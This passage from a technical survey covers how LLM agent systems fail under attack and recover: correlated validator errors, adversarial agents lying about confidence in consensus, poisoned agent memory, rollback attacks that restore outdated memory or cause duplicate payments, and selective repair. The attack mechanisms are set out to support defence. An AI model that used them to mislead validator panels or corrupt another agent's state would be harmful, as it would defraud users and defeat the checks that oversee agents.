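Recovery also helps only if the attacker has to repeat the work of compromising the agent. If the text that misled the agent is still in its inbox after a restart, the next compromise may take only minutes.

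### When more replicas make failure more likely

Replication can lower reliability even when replicas are compromised independently. *On the Reliability and Availability of Systems Tolerant to Stealth Intrusion* (Brandão and Bessani, 2011) models an attacker who attacks all replicas simultaneously. Each healthy replica is compromised at the same constant rate, intrusions go undetected, and the model initially includes no recovery.

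Let τ be the elapsed time, measured in units of the average time needed to compromise one replica. The probability that a given replica is still healthy is p = e^(−τ), which is also the reliability of a system with a single machine. A system of four replicas that tolerates one intrusion works as long as at least three are healthy, so its reliability is

R = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

| Elapsed time τ | One machine | Four replicas, one intrusion tolerated |
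|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.144 |

The two curves cross at τ ≈ 0.264. If one replica withstands attack for a year on average, replication helps for about the first three months and does harm after that. The attacker can compromise any two of the four replicas, which tends to take less time than compromising one particular machine. The expected time to failure is 1/4 + 1/3, or about 0.58, of the single machine's. With seven replicas and two tolerated intrusions, the fraction drops to 0.51.

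The result reverses if the attacker must attack the replicas one at a time, at the same intensity. The system then lasts f + 1 times as long as a single machine. Brandão and Bessani give the example of one person who has to visit several distant sites to deceive the staff at each. Agents that read email are closer to the parallel case, because sending a message to four agents takes hardly more effort than sending it to one.

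Replication and recovery work better together than alone. Recovery does nothing for the reliability of a single machine, since its first compromise is a failure. But if four replicas all return to a clean state before τ reaches 0.264, they remain more reliable than the single machine over any finite period. Recovering them one at a time is less effective, because they may never all be clean at once. In a comparison limited to four machines, Brandão and Bessani found that when recovery was slow enough, the best arrangement kept one machine in service and used the other three to prepare its replacements.

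### Votes with a shared cause of error

Copies of one language model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose five validators each make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong majority is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. Now suppose that half of each validator's errors come from one shared cause, such as a misleading phrase that the model always misreads. This cause is present in 5 percent of cases, and all five validators then err together. In the other 95 percent of cases, each errs independently with probability q. To keep the total at 10 percent, 0.05 + 0.95q must equal 0.1, so q ≈ 0.053. The probability of a wrong majority becomes

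0.05 + 0.95 × [10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵] ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 percent, six times the independent figure. More validators barely help. With 15, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.003 percent if errors are independent, but still 5 percent with the shared cause.

An attacker can trigger the shared cause of failure every time. If all five validators use the same model and some text always misleads it, the attack always succeeds. If the validators' answers vary randomly and independently, majority voting helps only against attacks that mislead each validator less than half the time. A text that misleads each validator with probability 0.3 misleads a majority 16 percent of the time, but at probability 0.7 it does so 84 percent of the time. Requiring all five to approve lowers the 84 percent to 17 percent, but then a single compromised validator can block every legitimate action.

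### Separate designs and separate models

The traditional remedy is design diversity. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same specification. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of Castro and Liskov's 1999 paper of the same name, explains that the aim is to confine each software error to at most a third of the replicas. It adds that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

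In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that independently developed versions of a program fail independently. He and Yu summarize the result as showing that such versions can still have correlated failures. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every team, even if the teams never communicate. Suppose one input in ten is hard, each version independently fails on half of the hard inputs, and none fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 5 percent of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.25 percent of them, but in this example they do so on 2.5 percent.

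Language models from different companies may share training data, and the same inputs may be hard for all of them. Attacks can also carry over between models, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's optimized emails did, although the attacks that Hofer and colleagues optimized on small open models did not. A mixture of models therefore gives some protection against some attacks, but its makers can't work out how much from the number of companies involved.

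### Six malicious agents out of seven

Some experiments seem to show that groups of language-model agents can far exceed the classical bound, which allows two malicious members in a group of seven. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that such groups can stay reliable when six of the seven are malicious.

The CP-WBFT method weights answers by confidence. Each agent answers a question and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, estimates it from the model's internal activations. With the classifier and all agents connected, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14 percent to 100 percent on both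 grade-school mathematics and a test of safety judgments.

The "malicious" agents, however, were weaker models that had not been told to deceive. In the version with stated confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the six others ran GPT-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per test on which strong models did well and weak models did much worse. In the fully connected mathematics test, 70 percent of the agents' first answers were correct. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones were right at least about 65 percent of the time.

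The final score of 100 percent also means that all six weaker agents ended with the correct answer. They followed the protocol and corrected themselves, which a real adversary would not do. The experiment shows that an able agent can lead less able ones to a right answer, and that confidence helps to identify it. This is a useful result about accidental errors, but it rests on only ten selected questions.

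### Agents that lie about their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT with adversaries that gave a weak model's answer and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the sender's stated confidence. Each SAC agent works as follows:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer.
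2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer from those that remain, or keeps its own.

The agents repeated the exchange six times. In most tests, the group had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary. The test on HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, had four strong agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. These are the results when every agent could communicate with every other:

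| Test and strong model | Strong agents right at the start | Honest majority right with CP-WBFT | Honest majority right with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

A single lying agent ruined the confidence-weighted vote on AIME 2025 because other agents adopted the answer with the highest stated confidence. SAC prevented most of this damage. On MATH-500, it also raised accuracy from 42 to 55 percent for the weak agents and from 68 to 72 percent for the strong ones.

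But in the HMMT-25 test, the strong agents all answered correctly before they communicated, and SAC lowered their accuracy to 93 percent. Communication is worthwhile when agents have something to learn from one another, but it exposes them to the adversaries even when they don't.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine agents that answered single questions without tools. The adversary didn't write persuasive arguments, plant instructions for the scoring model or adapt its answers to the scores. SAC depends on each agent's ability to recognize a correct answer, and an overconfident agent can discard the answers that would have corrected it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and calls collusion among agents severely under-studied.

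### Whether the experiments contradict the classical bound

Even with real liars, SAC did well with three adversaries among seven agents, one more than the classical bound permits. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the experiments measure a different property. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from one person and "retreat" from another cannot deduce what the commander told the other lieutenant. But an honest agent can find or check the answer to a mathematics problem alone, so a sufficiently capable one can be right however many of the others lie.

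These experiments therefore measure how well agents solve problems and resist persuasion. They do not show that the agents satisfy IC1, which requires all honest members to reach the same decision whatever the others do. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, six of the seven agents in a star-shaped network were weaker, including the one at the centre. On average, two of the seven finished with the right answer, but the group scored 100 percent because its decision was the answer with the highest average confidence.

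An honest agent can often check a calculation, a formal proof or a program that comes with good tests, but it cannot work out for itself a supplier's account number, what a manager said yesterday or which of two orders came first. If six of seven agents report a false account number, each of the six can behave exactly as an honest agent would if that number were correct. A user who sees only the agents' messages cannot tell which one is honest. For such facts, designers need either enough honest members or a record outside the group, such as the supplier register in the payment example.

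### Validators chosen by measured correlation

He and Yu propose to measure how often validators fail together and to choose them accordingly. Their system, Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA), reviews changes that agents want to make to cloud infrastructure. Let Fᵢ be 1 when validator i misjudges a proposal and 0 otherwise. The correlation between two validators is

ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) Var(Fⱼ))

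In the five-validator example above, the shared cause gives every pair a correlation of about 0.47, compared with zero for independent errors.

SQA selects a panel in which no two validators have a correlation above a set limit, which is lower for riskier changes. The panel must also include different models and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each approval has weight wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ reflects the validator's record in the field and cᵢ is the system's estimate of how much to trust that vote. The weights of the approvals must add up to at least a threshold for a change to pass, and certain roles can veto it.

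He and Yu tested a prototype on 120 unsafe changes, with five runs each:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| The proposing agent alone | 18.5% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% |
| SQA | 0.3% |
| SQA without weighting by confidence | 2.1% |
| SQA without vetoes | 3.7% |
| SQA without the diversity requirement | 6.9% |

Diversity mattered more than weighting. SQA also wrongly rejected 3.1 percent of safe changes, fewer than the other two. But the comparison with copies of one model favours SQA, because those copies all ran a compact model, while SQA's panels could include two frontier models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more capable validators.

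He and Yu also resampled the validators' decisions with an artificial correlation. The copies of one model would have approved 4.9 percent of unsafe changes at zero correlation and 21.0 percent at full correlation. Their actual rate was also 21.0 percent, which is consistent with the copies acting almost as one validator. SQA's rate rose from 0.1 to 8.4 percent over the same range.

The scenarios were synthetic, and He and Yu developed the system, wrote the rules for labelling the scenarios and checked the labels themselves. They estimated correlations from 100 further scenarios. Only 30 of these were unsafe, and they were spread over three fields. A validator that approves one unsafe change in five would have made about six such errors on those 30, too few to measure reliably how often two validators make the same error.

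Correlations between pairs can also miss failures of larger groups, as He and Yu acknowledge. Suppose three validators each err 10 percent of the time and every pair errs together 1 percent of the time, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. If the validators are fully independent, all three err together in 0.1 percent of cases. But with the same individual and pairwise error rates, the third could err every time the other two do, and all three would err together in 1 percent of cases. A rule that requires all three to approve would then fail ten times as often as it would with independent validators.

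The greatest gap is that nobody attacked the validators. They read the proposal and its evidence, either of which may contain planted text. He and Yu expect an injection made for one model to be less likely to work on others, but they did not test this, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails are a counterexample. Correlations from ordinary mistakes don't limit how often validators fail together when an attacker looks for text that misleads the whole panel. Giving validators different sources of evidence may protect the panel better than using different models. If one validator reads the supplier's email and another reads only the register that clerks confirm by telephone, a false email cannot mislead both.

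## Restoring an agent's own state after an attack

If a false email gets past every validator, the agent's state contains the attacker's data. Its memory may hold a wrong account number, and its plans and files may depend on that number. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the attack can remove all of this. Rollback helps only when the harm is in the agent's state, which was the case in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Even then, a restored agent can hold information that no longer matches its files or the outside world.

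### What a checkpoint saves

The recovery boundary is the set of state that a checkpoint captures and a rollback restores. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and found three kinds of boundary:

- Framework state is the agent software's own bookkeeping, such as the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. LangGraph, a library that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, saves it after each round of steps. CrewAI, which coordinates agents with different roles, saves it by default when a task finishes. Neither saves the project files the agents work on.
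- Workspace checkpoints add those files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, copies them just before it changes one, and Cline, a coding assistant, copies them afterwards. Both leave out running programs and installed software, and Hermes also skips any file larger than 10 MB.
- A virtual-machine checkpoint captures a whole simulated computer. E2B, a cloud service that gives agents isolated machines, saves the disk and the memory together, including running programs, but only when the developer's code requests it.

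No checkpoint of these kinds covers a bank, a mail server or another company's database.

### A recovered agent as a mixture of moments

Wu and colleagues describe an agent system as a set of processes 𝒫 = {P₁, …, Pₙ}. A process here is any part of the system whose state changes at its own pace, such as the conversation, a helper agent or the folder of files. A checkpoint saves the state sᵢ of each process Pᵢ in a subset K of 𝒫, called the checkpoint's recovery boundary.

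When the system rolls back at time tᵣ, each process in K returns to its saved state. A process Pⱼ outside K ends up in some other state ρⱼ, because it kept running or restarted from the beginning. The outside world W does not roll back at all. The agent therefore resumes from the configuration

X̂ = ((sᵢ)_{Pᵢ ∈ K} ⊕ (ρⱼ)_{Pⱼ ∉ K}, W(tᵣ))

where ⊕ joins the restored states with the unrestored ones. An agent might resume with Monday's conversation, Wednesday's files and Thursday's bank balance. Each part is genuine, but they never existed together. Extending K to every process removes the ρⱼ but still leaves W at its current state.

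Execution continuity requires that the security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects an agent carries across a recovery together be consistent with some valid, uninterrupted run. A rollback can violate this by producing a combination of states that no such run could reach, or by permitting a next step that no such run would allow, such as using a single approval twice.

An attacker can cause either violation without tampering with a checkpoint, while the recovery software works as documented. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the workflow, can influence some of what the agent reads, and can make a tool or service fail at a convenient moment.

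### Five ways to break continuity

**Missing state.** A checkpoint is incomplete if the resumed task depends on a process outside K. In a demonstration on Hermes, an agent removed malicious code from a project, which then passed a security scan. After a later failure, the user rolled back the files to the version before the cleanup. The scan result survived because it was outside the checkpoint, so the agent released the malicious version as verified. An agent may also recover its note that a configuration file is valid while the file itself is recreated from an old template that nobody has checked.

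**Mutually inconsistent state.** A checkpoint can contain all of an agent's state and still combine parts from different moments. It is causally consistent if, for every event it reflects, it also reflects the earlier events in the saved processes that led to that event. Suppose an agent repairs a security flaw, tests the result and notes that the tests passed. If the saved conversation dates from after the tests and the saved files from before the repair, the checkpoint includes the test result but not the repair. After restoring it, the agent may submit the flawed file. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, so they can create this mismatch themselves.

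**Changed external conditions.** A checkpoint can contain judgments that were correct when it was saved but no longer hold when the agent recovers. For example, an agent may save a list of employees who receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and the agent then rolls back to that checkpoint, it will send the next document to a former employee.

Wording whose meaning depends on external context makes such mismatches more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in their runs, most often "now", which occurred 222 times. A concrete date would keep its meaning after a rollback. Another safeguard is to check again before acting. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller that records the state of resources and permissions when it validates a recovery plan. If either has changed when the agent submits the plan for execution, the controller rejects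 the plan.

An operation replayed after a rollback may produce a different result. Wu and colleagues write an event as e = (a, ξ), where a is the operation and ξ stands for the chance factors that decide its result. On replay, a stays the same but ξ may differ. Suppose a release check runs a random sample of tests and finds a defect, but the system fails before saving that result. On replay, the sample may miss the defect, and the release goes ahead. An attacker who can force repeated rollbacks gets more chances for this to happen, just as retries give a planted instruction more chances to succeed.

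Rollback leaves external effects in place but can erase the agent's record of them. Suppose an agent requests a new access key from a cloud service and fails before recording it. After the rollback, it requests another. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it.

### One approval, two payments

Wu and colleagues demonstrated a forgotten effect with an invoice-payment workflow in LangGraph, modelled on a banking task from AgentDojo. The agent checks an invoice, obtains the user's approval, submits the payment, verifies the receipt and records the transaction. The payment and the receipt check are in the same step of the graph, and LangGraph saves the new state only after the whole step finishes.

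The payment service is honest and the user's approval is genuine. The receipt, however, comes from a separate remote service that the attacker controls. That service reports a failure after the payment has gone through, so the step never finishes. On recovery, LangGraph returns to its latest checkpoint, which dates from just after the approval:

| Moment | Agent's saved state | Payment service's records |
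|---|---|---|
| After the approval | Approved, not yet paid | No payment |
| After the payment, when the receipt check fails | Approved, not yet paid | One payment |
| After recovery | Approved, not yet paid | One payment |
| After the agent repeats the step | Paid once, if the receipt check now succeeds | Two payments |

The saved state was accurate when LangGraph wrote it and became false when the money moved. In the third row, the agent has a valid approval for a payment that has already happened, and nothing in its state shows this. The payment service accepts the repeated order because the order has no stable identifier to mark it as a duplicate. An accidental outage of the receipt service at that moment would have had the same effect, but an attacker can choose the moment.

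Recording the payment before making it does not solve the problem. If the system fails between the two operations, the agent will recover, find a record of a payment that was never made, and skip the payment. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, injecting a failure between the action and the record each time. Acting first led to a wrong outcome in 90 workflows, and recording first in 93. These rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice, because every test included a failure at that point.

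### Results by framework

Wu and colleagues measured how common the five problems are by running 347 tasks once in each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. Terminal-Bench provided 241 command-line tasks, and AgentBench provided 106 involving operating systems, databases and a simulated household. In each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own mechanism and checked for each problem. They replayed the rest of the run three times to test for different random outcomes.

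The table gives the share of each framework's 347 runs in which they confirmed the problem:

| Framework | What it saves | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed external conditions | Different outcome on replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Workspace files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
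| Cline | Workspace files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Virtual machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |
| All | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B avoided both internal mismatches because it saves the disk and memory at the same instant. Hermes and Cline were missing somewhat less state than the two frameworks that save no files, but they often restored files and conversation from different moments. Hermes, for example, restores the chosen version of the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation.

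The frameworks save at different times, so these figures are not a security ranking. CrewAI avoided outdated external conditions because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world. E2B saved after every tool call because the researchers chose that timing. The figures for forgotten effects are low because few of the benchmark tasks use an outside service.

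Wu and colleagues also counted a state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so many of the confirmed problems would be ordinary bugs unless an attacker found a way to exploit them. They built attacks from a sample of 30 confirmed problems. All 30 attacks succeeded, though they assumed that the agent had already loaded instructions written by the attacker.

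### Recovery data beyond the agent's reach

A compromised agent can delete or change anything it has permission to write, including backups. Blocking all writes to its own memory would also prevent it from learning. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* reports that three operating-system controls blocked all six attempted ways of changing a memory file in tests, but all three also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The working copy of the memory therefore has to remain writable, so a separate protected copy is necessary.

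The same study compared keeping that copy under the user account that ran the agent with keeping it under a separate account whose files the agent could not change. Both allowed recovery when the attack corrupted only the working files. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only the copy in the separate account survived. In a further test of eight attacks on memory, instructions and configuration, restoring from the separate account recovered the original files byte for byte every time.

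Recovery also discarded legitimate work. The experimenters had added one genuine update after each snapshot, and every successful restoration in the comparison removed it. Because the design set this loss at one update, they also examined 236 sessions without attacks to see how much a rollback might discard in ordinary use. The median session changed one item of the agent's persistent state, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items, depending on the type of work.

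An attacker can make an agent run on an old version of its memory even if the backup is protected. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose agent keeps a file naming the approved code-review services. The first version approves an outside vendor, and a later one forbids sending that vendor confidential code. If an attacker restores the first version, the agent sends the vendor confidential code. Inspecting the file does not reveal the attack, because the company wrote every word of it, and any signature on it is still valid.

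In Jin and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded in all ten trials against an ordinary agent and in seven to ten out of ten against each of five published defences. Their own system stopped it every time. Before each cycle of planning and action, the system computes a checksum of the agent's tool descriptions and memory and compares it with the latest entry in a ledger on separate, hardware-protected machines. A version number stored beside the memory would not have helped, since the attacker would have rolled it back too.

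The ledger also helps with recovery because it preserves the order of all earlier states. In all ten trials, the system returned to the last clean state after a prompt injection had left hostile text in the agent's state. But the ledger proves only the authenticity and order of the states, so an auditor still has to determine which entry introduced the hostile text.

### How far back to go

Suppose the harness saves the agent's state every night, and a false account number enters the supplier record on day 1. By the time the company discovers it on day 9, every checkpoint saved since then contains the false number. A full rollback to the last clean checkpoint removes it but also erases eight days of work.

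Choosing a checkpoint is harder if nobody knows when the false number arrived. Restoring one that is too recent brings the number back, while restoring one that is too old discards work unnecessarily. The experiments on self-hosted agents avoided this problem because the researchers always knew which snapshot was clean. They describe how to choose a trustworthy recovery point as unresolved.

A known false value is relatively easy to date. The company can compare the supplier's account in an old checkpoint with an independent register. If the record stayed false after it changed, each comparison halves the range of possible dates, so seven comparisons are enough for 90 nightly checkpoints. But this only dates the change to that one record. The attacker may have planted something else a week earlier, or the same email may have changed a second record that looks harmless.

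Alarms are an unreliable way to date an attack. In the tests on self-hosted agents, a program that reports changed files flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged 32 of 60 ordinary sessions. Some statistical methods raised fewer false alarms, but they could evaluate only 23 of the 55 attacks.

The clean checkpoint may also be gone before it is needed. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and creates at most one per folder per turn. Twenty more turns that change files in a single folder could therefore displace the last clean one, so an attacker may only have to wait while the agent works normally.

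### Selective repair

Selective repair removes the bad record and whatever descended from it, and keeps the rest. The idea comes from work on ordinary computers. Goel, Po and colleagues (2005), in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, observed that restoring a snapshot after a break-in also throws away useful data, which people then have to recover by hand. Taser keeps a log of operations on files, programs and network connections, and uses it in three steps:

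1. It starts from something suspicious, such as a strange file, and follows the log backwards to find possible sources of the attack. An administrator chooses the actual ones.
2. It follows the log forwards from those sources and marks everything they influenced. If a marked program writes a file, Taser marks the file. If another program reads that file, it marks that program too.
3. It takes earlier versions of the marked files from a snapshot and repeats only the legitimate changes to them. Unmarked files stay as they are.

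Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the basic rules in the second step create many false dependencies, for example because nearly every program reads a few shared files. More optimistic rules ignore some dependencies and preserve more work, but they can miss part of the attack. They also leave conflicts, such as a legitimate file inside a folder that the attacker created. These conflicts become more likely the longer the attack goes undetected.

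Five years later, Kim, Wang and colleagues presented Retro in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. Retro re-runs actions instead of only marking them. An administrator identifies the attacker's first action. Retro undoes what that action changed, then re-runs later actions whose inputs are now different, until the differences stop spreading. It skips an action if the part of the input that the action used has not changed. For example, suppose an attacker added an account to the password file and Alice later logged in. Her login depended only on her own entry, so Retro may not need to repeat it.

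According to Kim and colleagues, Taser wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files, while Retro repaired the same attacks without such errors. In ten test scenarios, Retro needed no help from the user in six, the user's confirmation in two and some manual work in two. Retro's logging slowed programs by 35 to 127 percent, and the logs took up 4 to 150 GB a day. Retro cannot undo an intrusion once it has deleted the relevant logs to free space.

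Selective repair of an agent's memory follows the same pattern. In the supplier example, a monthly summary and a draft payment might derive from the false account number, while notes on another supplier do not. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that records which items the agent derived from which others. When someone retracts an item, the system follows these links and handles each derived item according to its type. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from sources that remain valid. For tool actions, it issues an offsetting action if one is possible and otherwise records that the effect has escaped.

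*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective rule for derived memories that have lost their support. The system quarantines such a memory only if it contains a number, identifier, date or status term that appears in the faulty memory but not in any clean one. If the system can identify the step that produced the faulty memory, it also repeats that step to generate a corrected version.

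Removing poisoned memories is easier than removing them while preserving the harmless ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, harness and language model. Repair removed the poison in 86.3 percent of the successfully poisoned cases, but it both removed the poison and preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5 percent.

A test needs to measure both, since deleting the whole memory always removes the poison. PurgeBench, a test that *memorywire* (2026) describes, plants 30 false entries and calculates

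RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

where ER is the share of the poison that the repair removes, UR measures how much useful memory remains, and RR measures how well the repair prevents the poison from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. A repair that removes all the poison for good but keeps only half of the useful memory scores 0.67.

A record of where each entry came from helped recovery most in this test. Detectors that inspected the entries' content scored only 0.036, because they looked for typical injection wording and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. PurgeBench and memorywire have the same developers, so an independent test of this finding would be useful.

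### Incomplete lineage

Lineage is the record of which items came from which others. It is hard to keep accurately for a language model because the model reads everything in its context at once. A harness can log what the context contained when the model wrote a note, but not which parts influenced the note. It can also prompt the model to list its sources, but the list may be incomplete.

Suppose the supplier agent has written 200 memory records since day 1. One is the false account number, 11 descend from it and 188 are sound. The false number or one of its descendants was in the context when the agent wrote 70 of the other records, including all 11 descendants. For 8 of those 11, the sources that the model named lead back to the false number. The company then has three options:

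| Repair | False number and descendants left | Sound records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback to before day 1 | 0 | 188 |
| Remove everything written with tainted content in the context | 0 | 59 |
| Remove only what the named sources lead to | 3 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but Goel and colleagues found the same trade-off in file systems. If the agent keeps the supplier list in its context all the time, the second option removes nearly as much as a full rollback. The third option looks precise but leaves poisoned state behind, because a repair cannot reach a descendant that the harness never linked to its source. *MemTX* acknowledges this limit.

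Some descendants also contain nothing a search could match. The agent might have concluded from the false email that suppliers often announce new bank details by email. This conclusion contains no account number or date, so the rule in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* could leave it active, and it would make the next fraud easier.

Links can also be missing where an attack enters. In the study of self-hosted agents, the operating system always identified the altered file and the program that wrote it. But in 8 of 21 attacks, the hostile text arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the agent had read no file that the system could connect to the change.

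Attacks spread over several sessions are even harder to trace. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a follow-up by Taser's developers, reports that Taser worked well on attacks within one session, but that linking several sessions remained difficult. Memory poisoning usually involves at least two sessions.

Re-running the affected steps, as Retro does, only partly compensates for missing links. Retro can stop when a repeated program behaves as it did originally. But a language model may write a different plan from the same input, and the differences can then keep spreading for reasons unrelated to the attack. Selective repair also produces a memory state that never existed before, so that state needs the same check for execution continuity as a restored checkpoint. For instance, a surviving note that a payment is "ready to send" is unsafe if the repair has removed the account number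 the note relied on.

Research offers little guidance on how well repairing descendants works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes the evidence on repairing descendants as sparse. It also points out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while recovery has to deal with every place where the bad influence could become active again.

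Selective repair is therefore reasonable when the point of entry is known, the log covers the whole period since, and few later records depend on the false one. If any of these conditions fails and the agent can cause serious harm, a full rollback is safer. The company can often recover part of the lost work from records that never passed through the agent's memory. In the supplier example, the company could restore the agent's state from before day 1, take the account numbers from the register and rebuild the list of paid invoices from bank statements before letting the agent pay anyone.

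## Repairing outside effects and resuming the task safely

Restoring the supplier-payment agent to a clean checkpoint removes the false account number from its memory, but the 8,400 euros stay in the attacker's account. A rollback also can't recall an email or make a recipient forget a secret. Repairing such effects requires new actions outside the agent, such as asking the bank to return the money. These actions need their own permissions, and they can fail, run twice or reach the wrong party, just as the original actions could.

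### Sagas

A long database transaction can hold on to resources for hours and delay many shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, therefore proposed the saga, a long transaction written as a sequence of shorter ones that the database can interleave with other work. Either every step completes, or the database runs offsetting actions to amend what the completed steps did. If Tᵢ is a step and Cᵢ its offsetting action, a saga that fails at step j executes

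T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The offsetting actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. In one example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If Cologne has no rooms, the system cancels the earlier bookings under each company's rules and plans again. It keeps confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the language model's context, because the model may lose track of them in a long conversation. It also records which bookings depend on which others, so that it can repair only those the failure affects.

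An offsetting action rarely restores the original situation exactly. For example, an airline may keep a fee when a booking is cancelled. Chang and Geng's experiments with SagaLLM also provide little evidence about offsetting in practice. Their four planning problems, such as getting a family home for a dinner after one member's flight is delayed, test whether agents remember constraints while revising a schedule. The problems involve no real bookings and no attacker.

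Each step of a saga takes effect before the whole sequence finishes, so a thief can withdraw a payment before the refund request arrives. An attacker who can make the last of five bookings fail can cost the user up to four cancellation fees, and can do it again after the agent replans. If the agent takes the arguments for an offsetting action from poisoned memory, it may cancel the wrong booking or send a refund to the thief, so the harness should take them from the service's record of the original action.

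### Requests with an unknown outcome

Before a system can offset an action, it has to determine whether the action happened. If an agent submits a payment and the connection times out, the bank may never have received the request, may have executed it and lost the reply, or may still be processing it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) therefore treats a retry after a temporary error as appropriate only when repeating the action is safe.

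An idempotence key is a label that a client attaches to a request so that the request can be repeated safely. The service carries out the request at most once for each key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. An agent can then resend a payment request with the same key until it gets an answer, without paying twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much these keys help by running nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. It recorded every effect in a ledger the agents couldn't see. If the service had executed a request and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost never duplicated the action (0.5 percent of episodes), because they checked before retrying. If the request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing, and duplicated the action in 56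 percent of episodes. If the network delivered one request twice, the action ran twice in 74 percent of episodes.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Let a request time out, let λ be the delay before an effect becomes visible to a check, and suppose that the agent always completes the task within time T when the original request has been lost. To do so, it must send the request again within T. Now suppose that the original request isn't lost but takes effect after a delay δ. If

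δ > T + λ

the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases until it resends, so it resends in both, and the action happens twice. With T = 5 minutes and λ = 2 minutes, any request that arrives more than 7 minutes late causes a duplicate.

Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. In tests with delays of up to two hours, an hour's wait led to the action running exactly once in 84 percent of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. When the harness attached a key to every action, the success rate was 94 percent and the average time was 1.5 minutes. None of the tests included an attacker, but someone who can delay network traffic can choose the delay δ and make waiting fail every time.

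### Keys and rewritten requests

When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98 percent of faulted episodes without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the late-request tests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which duplicated the action. In two other retries, the agent invented a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68 percent of them duplicated the action.

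Rollback makes this problem worse because the model writes the request again and may phrase it differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that advice to make tool calls safe to retry assumes the second call is identical to the first. Ordinary programs repeat the call exactly, but language models often don't, and a service treats the reworded request as new. The ACRFence system records irreversible effects and, after a restore, requires the agent either to replay what it did before or to start an explicit new branch.

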